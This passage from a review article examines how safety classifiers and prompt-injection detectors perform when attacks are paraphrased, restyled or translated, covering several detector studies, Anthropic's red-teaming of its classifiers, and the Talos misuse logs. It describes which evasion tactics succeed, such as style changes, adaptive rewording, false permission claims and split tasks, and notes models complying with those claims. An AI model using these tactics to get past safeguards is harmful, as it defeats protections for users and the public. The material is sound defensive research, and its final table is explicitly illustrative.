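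Armstrong rewrote the passages in four ways: translation into another language and back, paraphrase, restyling in the register of company filings, and a rewrite meant to hide the source. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier that counts short character sequences. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Rewrite | Trained on originals only | Trained on all four rewrites | Trained on the other three rewrites |
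|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Style change | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Hiding the source | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Accuracy was over 99% on every kind of rewrite included in the classifier's training. Leaving out paraphrase did not lower accuracy, perhaps because the source-hiding rewrites are a similar kind of text. Leaving out the style change lowered accuracy to 83.4%, much better than the 49.0% without any rewrites in training. Armstrong warns that all four are related forms of rewriting, so accuracy on a truly new kind could be lower. Kale and Vishwanath's retrained injection classifier had a similar limit, improving most on the template used to retrain it.

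A classifier that can't recognise a rewritten text might at least abstain from classifying it. Armstrong tested this with conformal prediction, which here lists every source that remains plausible, with a target of including the right source 95% of the time. If the list contained exactly one source, the detector returned it. Otherwise, it abstained.

Abstaining kept the detector from naming a single wrong source for all but 0.3% of paraphrases, but it abstained on 94% of them. After the style change, it named a single source for 54.7% of passages, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. For one of the seven models, it confidently named the wrong source for 86% of the passages.

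The method had learned what counts as plausible from passages in their original style, and changing the style evidently made many passages look as if a different model had written them. Safety cascades could fail in the same way, as suggested by the injections that Biswas's detectors missed with high confidence.

### Training on injections in several styles

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector that removes suspicious sentences from a document before an agent reads it. For each sentence $s_j$ in a document $s$, it computes

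$$x_j = \big[\,\phi(s_j),\ \ \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j})\,\big],$$

where $\phi$ turns text into a list of numbers, $q$ is the user's request and $s_{-j}$ is the document without the sentence. The second part measures how much the sentence changes the whole, so a planted instruction may stand out even in unfamiliar words. A small neural network then classifies $x_j$.

To prepare this detector for rewritten attacks, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each planted instruction up to three times in each of seven styles. The training loss weights these rewrites by $\alpha$ and the original data by $1-\alpha$. They then measured how many tasks an agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed when it was not under attack, and how many attacks succeeded when an automated attacker revised its wording after each failure. The detector's training data imitated AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks,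 while AgentDyn has longer tasks and includes tools absent from that data.

| Weight on rewrites | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
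| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

Most of the protection came from the detector itself. Before any training on rewrites, 8.0% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded. PIGuard, which led the prompt-injection test in BELLS-O, stopped every standard attack in AgentDojo, but 26.7% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could revise the wording.

Training on rewrites cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 8.0% to 3.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell by 7 percentage points. At higher weights, the detector deleted so much text that the agent could hardly work. On AgentDyn with a weight of 0.1, the agent completed no tasks, so blocking attacks there had little value.

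The smaller differences on AgentDyn may be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold of the detector without rewrites from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 37% to 23%, even though a higher threshold should have deleted fewer sentences and let the agent complete at least as many tasks.

It's also unclear whether the seven styles contributed much to the improvement. In another version of the training, Liu and colleagues made small changes to the numbers in $x_j$ instead of rewriting any text. At a weight of 0.01, the agent completed 49.4% of the AgentDojo tasks and 4.2% of attacks succeeded, almost the same as with the rewritten text. Both methods may simply teach the detector to flag a wider range of sentences similar to the known injections. A test with one style left out would help settle this, but Liu and colleagues report results only for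 the whole agent.

### Synthetic data from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers on a much broader mix of rewrites. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and allow. A language model without safety training generates harmful and harmless conversations for each item. The team then translates and paraphrases these conversations, varies the surrounding instructions, applies known jailbreak techniques and combines these changes. They train one classifier to classify the user's prompts and another to classify the model's answers.

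Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transforms absent from this augmentation. They had removed attempts that no longer drew a harmful answer from an unprotected model. The system blocked 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

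The 95% is good evidence that the system can block unfamiliar attacks, but it counts the model's own refusals as well as blocks by either classifier, so it isn't a detection rate for rewritten text. The classifier that judges answers did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. According to Sharma and colleagues, this is because the held-out techniques were new only to the classifier that judges prompts, and because many of them seem to have made the model's answers worse and more suspicious-looking. Judging the answer could be a useful defence against restyled requests, because the answer may come back in ordinary language.

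All 5,681 attempts were versions of ten questions about chemical weapons, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise detection on the jailbreak collection that includes the held-out attempts, so the result may slightly overstate detection.

They also varied the number of transforms in the training data while keeping the amount of data fixed. More transforms generally raised the TPR at the same FPR, which is fairly direct evidence that variety helps. But they don't report separate results for paraphrase, translation or style change, so it isn't clear which transforms helped or which kinds of rewriting still evaded detection.

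About 183 active human participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't apply to the later classifiers with few false alarms.

Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the participants' prompts to see what each defence contributed. The safety-trained model alone gave harmful answers to about 14%. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Harmless-sounding paraphrases were common in the most successful reports, but Sharma and colleagues think these mostly exploited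 weaknesses in the automatic grading.

Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to Anthropic's newer exchange classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design. The rate was about half as high, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Some disguises that make detection harder also make the answers less useful. In the same study, two attacks that split up the request and obscured the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

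### Rewriting the input in a neutral style

Rewriting prompts in a neutral style doesn't require predicting which styles users will choose. *Say It Differently* (2025) reports that restyled attacks on a small Llama model succeeded far less often after GPT-4.1 rewrote the prompts neutrally. The experiment measured the model's answers, not a classifier's verdicts, and part of the benefit could come from GPT-4.1 softening the requests.

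How much neutral rewriting helps a classifier depends on which cues the classifier uses. The rewriting removes style cues from every text, including undisguised ones. In the two-cue model, Classifier A would lose few detections, but Classifier B would lose most of its detections, so the defence would do as much damage as the attack. It would also stop B's false alarms on harmless texts in the suspicious style. An operator could retrain B on neutral texts, which would force it to rely on content.

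Paraphrasing text before scoring it can remove evidence that machine-text detectors rely on. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this defence on 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents, paraphrasing each five times and scoring the paraphrases instead of the originals. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.95 to 0.81. It fell further, from 0.96 to 0.77, when an attacker had already paraphrased the machine-written documents, which is the situation the defence was designed for.

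Paraphrasing lowered the average score of the machine-written documents from 4.56 to −0.50, slightly below the average for human documents before paraphrasing (−0.24). A threshold set on the original texts would therefore miss most of the machine-written ones. A detector of harmful subject matter should be less affected, because a paraphrase is meant to keep the subject, but the experiment didn't test such a detector.

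Neutral rewriting can also create false alarms. A scene from a novel might lose the signs that it is fiction, and a summary-like rewrite of a news report might drop the quotation marks around a threat. Resetting the threshold using harmless texts rewritten by the same model would control the overall FPR, though not the FPR for every kind of text. Another option is to score both the original and the rewrite, and flag the text if either score is too high. This keeps the evidence in the original, but if each check has an FPR of 1%, the combined rate can reach 2%.

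The extra model also takes time. The closest measurements come from Liu and colleagues' tests of DataFilter, a language model that deletes instructions from documents before an agent reads them. With DataFilter, the agent took 2.3 times as long on AgentDojo and 3.2 times as long on AgentDyn, while their own small classifier added almost no time. A model that neutralises style would have to process each text in much the same way, though a short chat message would take less time than a long document.

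Rewording can also get past the preprocessing model. On AgentDojo, DataFilter cut the success rate of standard attacks from 59.6% to 12.8%, but when the attacker could revise the wording, it cut the rate only from 52.5% to 33.8%. On AgentDyn, it cut the success rate of these revised attacks only from 35.1% to 31.8%.

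## What can a classifier's baseline score be relied on to show?

Operators use a classifier's baseline score to choose a filter, researchers compare new detection methods against it, and developers cite it as evidence that a system is safe. Each use requires evidence beyond the score. Operators need error rates on traffic like their own, and researchers need a baseline classifier with the same tuning and training data as the new method. Developers who claim safety need to know how well the filter works when people repeatedly try to get past it.

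### Choosing a filter

A deployed filter normally applies one threshold to all its traffic. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, point out that published evaluations of attack detectors often use a different threshold for each dataset or don't disclose the threshold at all. For their own detector, they chose a single threshold with a false positive rate of at most 1% over 16 public benchmarks. When they compared it with a rival, they adjusted the threshold to match the rival's published false positive rate, so a higher true positive rate couldn't come simply from more false alarms.

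The mix of harmful and harmless texts also affects the score. A detector that flagged every text in Goehausen and Sousa's collection would have an F1 of 84.4 out of 100, because about 73% of the texts are attacks. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested their Polish classifier, which covers five categories of harm, on a benchmark where 97% of the texts concern crime. Labelling every text as crime and nothing else gives an F1 of 91.0 when the counts for all five categories are pooled.

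That benchmark was also poorly suited to setting thresholds because it contains almost no harmless text. With thresholds chosen on it, the classifier flagged every harmless text as crime. Górski and colleagues then set thresholds on a balanced collection, which made the filter usable, but it caught fewer of the adversarial texts. An operator can avoid this problem by first setting the threshold on their own harmless messages, then measuring the true positive rate on harmful texts written in the styles their users use.

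### Monitoring a deployed filter

Suppose a platform handles a million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 95%. Each day it flags 9,999 harmless messages and 95 harmful ones, for a total of 10,094. If the harmful messages then change style and the TPR falls to 9%, as it did for the style-dependent classifier in the two-cue model, it flags only 9 harmful messages and the total falls to 10,008.

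The platform now misses 91 harmful messages a day instead of 5, but the number of flags has dropped by only 86, or less than 1%. Chance alone would hide a change that small. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the daily number of false alarms would have a standard deviation of about 99. A stricter threshold makes the drop in detection easier to see. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same classifier's daily flags would fall from 1,082 to 1,002, a drop of about 2.5 standard deviations, though real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes.

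Reviewing the flagged messages would help, because reviewers would find about nine harmful messages per 1,000 flags before the change and one after it. But they would see the same drop if people had sent fewer harmful messages.

Seeded test cases avoid that ambiguity. The operator regularly sends known harmful messages through the classifier and counts how many it flags. Some of these messages have to be in the new style, because the classifier would still flag about 95 of 100 in the original style but only about 9 of 100 in the new one. The operator could then discover the drop before any user had switched styles.

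Audits of unflagged traffic can reveal styles that nobody thought to seed, but random audits need large samples. After the collapse, only about one unflagged message in 10,900 is harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 has a 40% chance of containing none. Running a second classifier that relies on different cues on the unflagged traffic could narrow the search. If it caught 80% of the harmful messages and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about one in 137 of the messages it flagged would be harmful, and reviewers could expect to find three or four in a random sample of 500 flagged messages.

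### Familiar prompts and novel ones

A good score on public benchmarks may not carry over to new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a request as professional work, such as academic research or company security testing. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

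Accuracy makes some of the losses look larger than they are. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with about 7% of the new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when they make up a smaller share of the set, even if it detects harm equally well. The last column of the table removes this effect by estimating the TPR from Young's totals, assuming each guard had the same FPR on both sets. The assumption could shift the estimates for new prompts by up to about 7 points.

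| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Estimated TPR, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 91% → 30% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 85% → 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 83% → 44% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 66.2% → 27.6% | 49% → 23% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 59% → 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 50% → 48% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 22% → 19% |

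The true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful prompts caught, fell by more than half for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard on the new prompts. It fell only about 3 points for the larger Llama Guard 3, so most of that model's 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

Llama Guard's TPR of 22% on the public prompts is surprising, because Bassani and Sanchez found that the same model flagged 99% of plainly harmful prompts. The likely reason is that about 700 of Young's 800 harmful public prompts are jailbreaks, which can tell a model to drop its rules without mentioning a harmful subject. Llama Guard screens for harmful subjects, so the two baselines measure different things.

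Some of the misses on new prompts are also debatable. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A guard against harmful content could reasonably pass both.

Young suggests that contamination may explain the gap, meaning that developers may have trained the guards on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove this, since the new prompts differ in style and may be harder. Górski and colleagues did find contamination in their own training data, which contained 899 of the 900 items of another Polish benchmark, and they stopped using that benchmark as a test.

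Removing copied items may not be enough. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes "distributional" contamination, in which test items are new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that a model can answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. A safety classifier could similarly do well on new prompts because they are written in the usual benchmark style. Young didn't rewrite the public prompts in professional settings, so the results can't separate the effect of memorised prompts from that of a familiar style.

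A classifier can score consistently across instruction templates and still do worse on new prompts. Young ran five of the guards with seven templates, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point. Young takes this as a sign that Qwen3Guard understands harm, but Qwen3Guard also had the largest drop on new prompts. The smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy varied by 20.7 points, so its baseline depends heavily on the tester's choice of template.

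### A fair baseline for a new method

A new method can beat a baseline classifier because the researchers put less work into the baseline. Górski and colleagues' classifier seemed to have a clear lead over an earlier Polish one in average F1 across the five categories, but the lead disappeared when they tuned the thresholds of both classifiers instead of only their own. Their classifier kept a small lead in pooled F1, but labelling everything as crime scores 91.0 on that measure.

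The test also has to match what the baseline classifier was built to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's injection detector had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. But those prompts are probably plain requests, half of them harmful, so the zero may come from testing the detector on the wrong task, as in Fomin's comparison.

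Differences in training data matter too. Goehausen and Sousa trained their detector on four-fifths of their pooled data and tested it on the rest, then compared its scores with the published scores of other detectors that may not have been trained on those datasets. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests showed that training on data from the same datasets used for testing can be a large advantage. When Goehausen and Sousa ran such a test, their detector did substantially worse than average on one dataset of role-playing prompts.

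If a new method is supposed to withstand rewriting, the baseline classifier should train on the same rewrites as the new method. Otherwise the comparison may show only the benefit of training on those rewrites, as the results for Wu and colleagues' fake-news detector suggest.

### Ordinary users and determined misusers

Many people restyle text without trying to evade a classifier. Asking a writing assistant for a more professional version may remove the cues a classifier depends on, as the tests of Copilot and Apple Intelligence suggest. These users normally submit one version, so the average TPR and FPR under common style changes are a good guide to the rates an operator will see.

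A determined misuser can try again. If each new version has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. But each failed attempt raises a flag, and if the operator suspends an account at its third flag, the misuser's chance of getting through before suspension is 14%. At an FPR of 1%, the same rule would suspend about 8% of harmless users who send 100 messages. Real attempts aren't independent, and a suspended misuser may open another account, but the operator's response to flags still matters as well as the TPR.

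*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by Cisco Talos in August 2026, is the best recent evidence on how people who misuse AI phrase their requests. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, studied prompt logs recovered from people using AI for cybercrime, fraud and security research. Most often, people claimed that they had permission, and the model complied. Others split a task across several sessions, and one group worded its agents' instructions neutrally. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. When models objected, some people kept arguing, and one switched to an uncensored model.

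Of these methods, only neutral wording changes the style of a request. A false claim of permission adds context that a classifier can't verify from the text alone, even if it handles every paraphrase perfectly. When someone splits up a task, each part may be harmless by itself, so detection requires looking at the whole conversation or account. Better robustness to paraphrase would therefore have stopped few of the misusers in these logs.

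The logs may not represent misusers in general. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers exposed the logs by accident, so careful hackers are probably underrepresented. Cisco Talos doesn't report how many people it studied or what share of their requests failed. It also looked at whether models complied, which depends on the models' own refusals as well as any classifiers around them. If simple claims of permission stopped working, misusers might put more effort into rewording their requests.

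### Can anyone prove that a filter is complete?

A baseline score cannot show that a classifier will catch every rewording. Even if the classifier flags all 100 rewrites in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, and that limit applies only to similar rewrites that were not chosen for their ability to evade the classifier.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that a complete filter is impossible. The paper, which appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It starts from the fact that any policy against harmful prompts forbids infinitely many of them, since people can always lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text.

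Take a large number $n$ and the statement "every program that prints prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Now suppose that a checker could verify a proof of it for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program's length is roughly

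$$\log_2 n + c,$$

where $\log_2 n$ is the space needed to store $n$ and $c$ is the fixed length of the rest of the code. For large $n$, this is less than $n$. The program would print a prompt that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof alone. The checker can't verify a fact about the length of programs that print a prompt, but a filter can block a harmful prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that blocks everything is finite and lets no harmful prompt through. To rule out every useful filter, a proof would have to require that filters let harmless prompts through, and Vassilev's doesn't.

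Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a related theorem about computer programs. A gatekeeper that needs checkable evidence for each approval can't approve every safe program while rejecting every unsafe one, because this would sometimes require proving that a computation never stops. It can still reject every unsafe program if it also rejects some safe ones. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found the obstacle to be "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs are a poor stand-in for real messages, but the result illustrates how a limit that is absolute in the worst case may seldom matter in ordinary cases.

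Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, we can't infer from it how often a filter fails on typical text, because it would apply equally to a classifier that catches 95% of restyled messages and one that catches 9%. The proof also gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, as Vassilev notes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev is a scientist, presented the result in June 2026 as a reason for continuous monitoring. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

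A safety claim of this kind can be tested. A developer would have to show how long skilled people took to get past the system, how quickly the team fixed the weaknesses those people found, and how much harm a single miss could do. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype, which is evidence on the first point.

### A minimum report

The table uses made-up figures to show the minimum an evaluation should report about rewriting. The testers set the threshold in advance on ordinary harmless texts and used the same one for every row. They made ten versions of each text with each transform, and readers confirmed that the harmful ones were still harmful. The last column gives the worst case, the share of harmful texts for which the classifier missed at least one of the ten versions.

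| Transform | In the training data? | TPR | FPR | Harmful texts with at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 95% | 1.0% | Not applicable |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 93% | 1.1% | 15% |
| Formal style | Yes | 90% | 1.6% | 24% |
| Casual style | No, held out | 58% | 0.9% | 74% |
| Summary | No, held out | 71% | 0.7% | 55% |
| Translation into Turkish | No, held out | 66% | 3.8% | 60% |

This classifier's baseline score of 95% is a fair guide to how well it performs on paraphrased text but a poor guide to its performance on casual text, where someone with ten attempts could get about three-quarters of the harmful texts through. The report should also give the number of original texts and a confidence interval for each rate.
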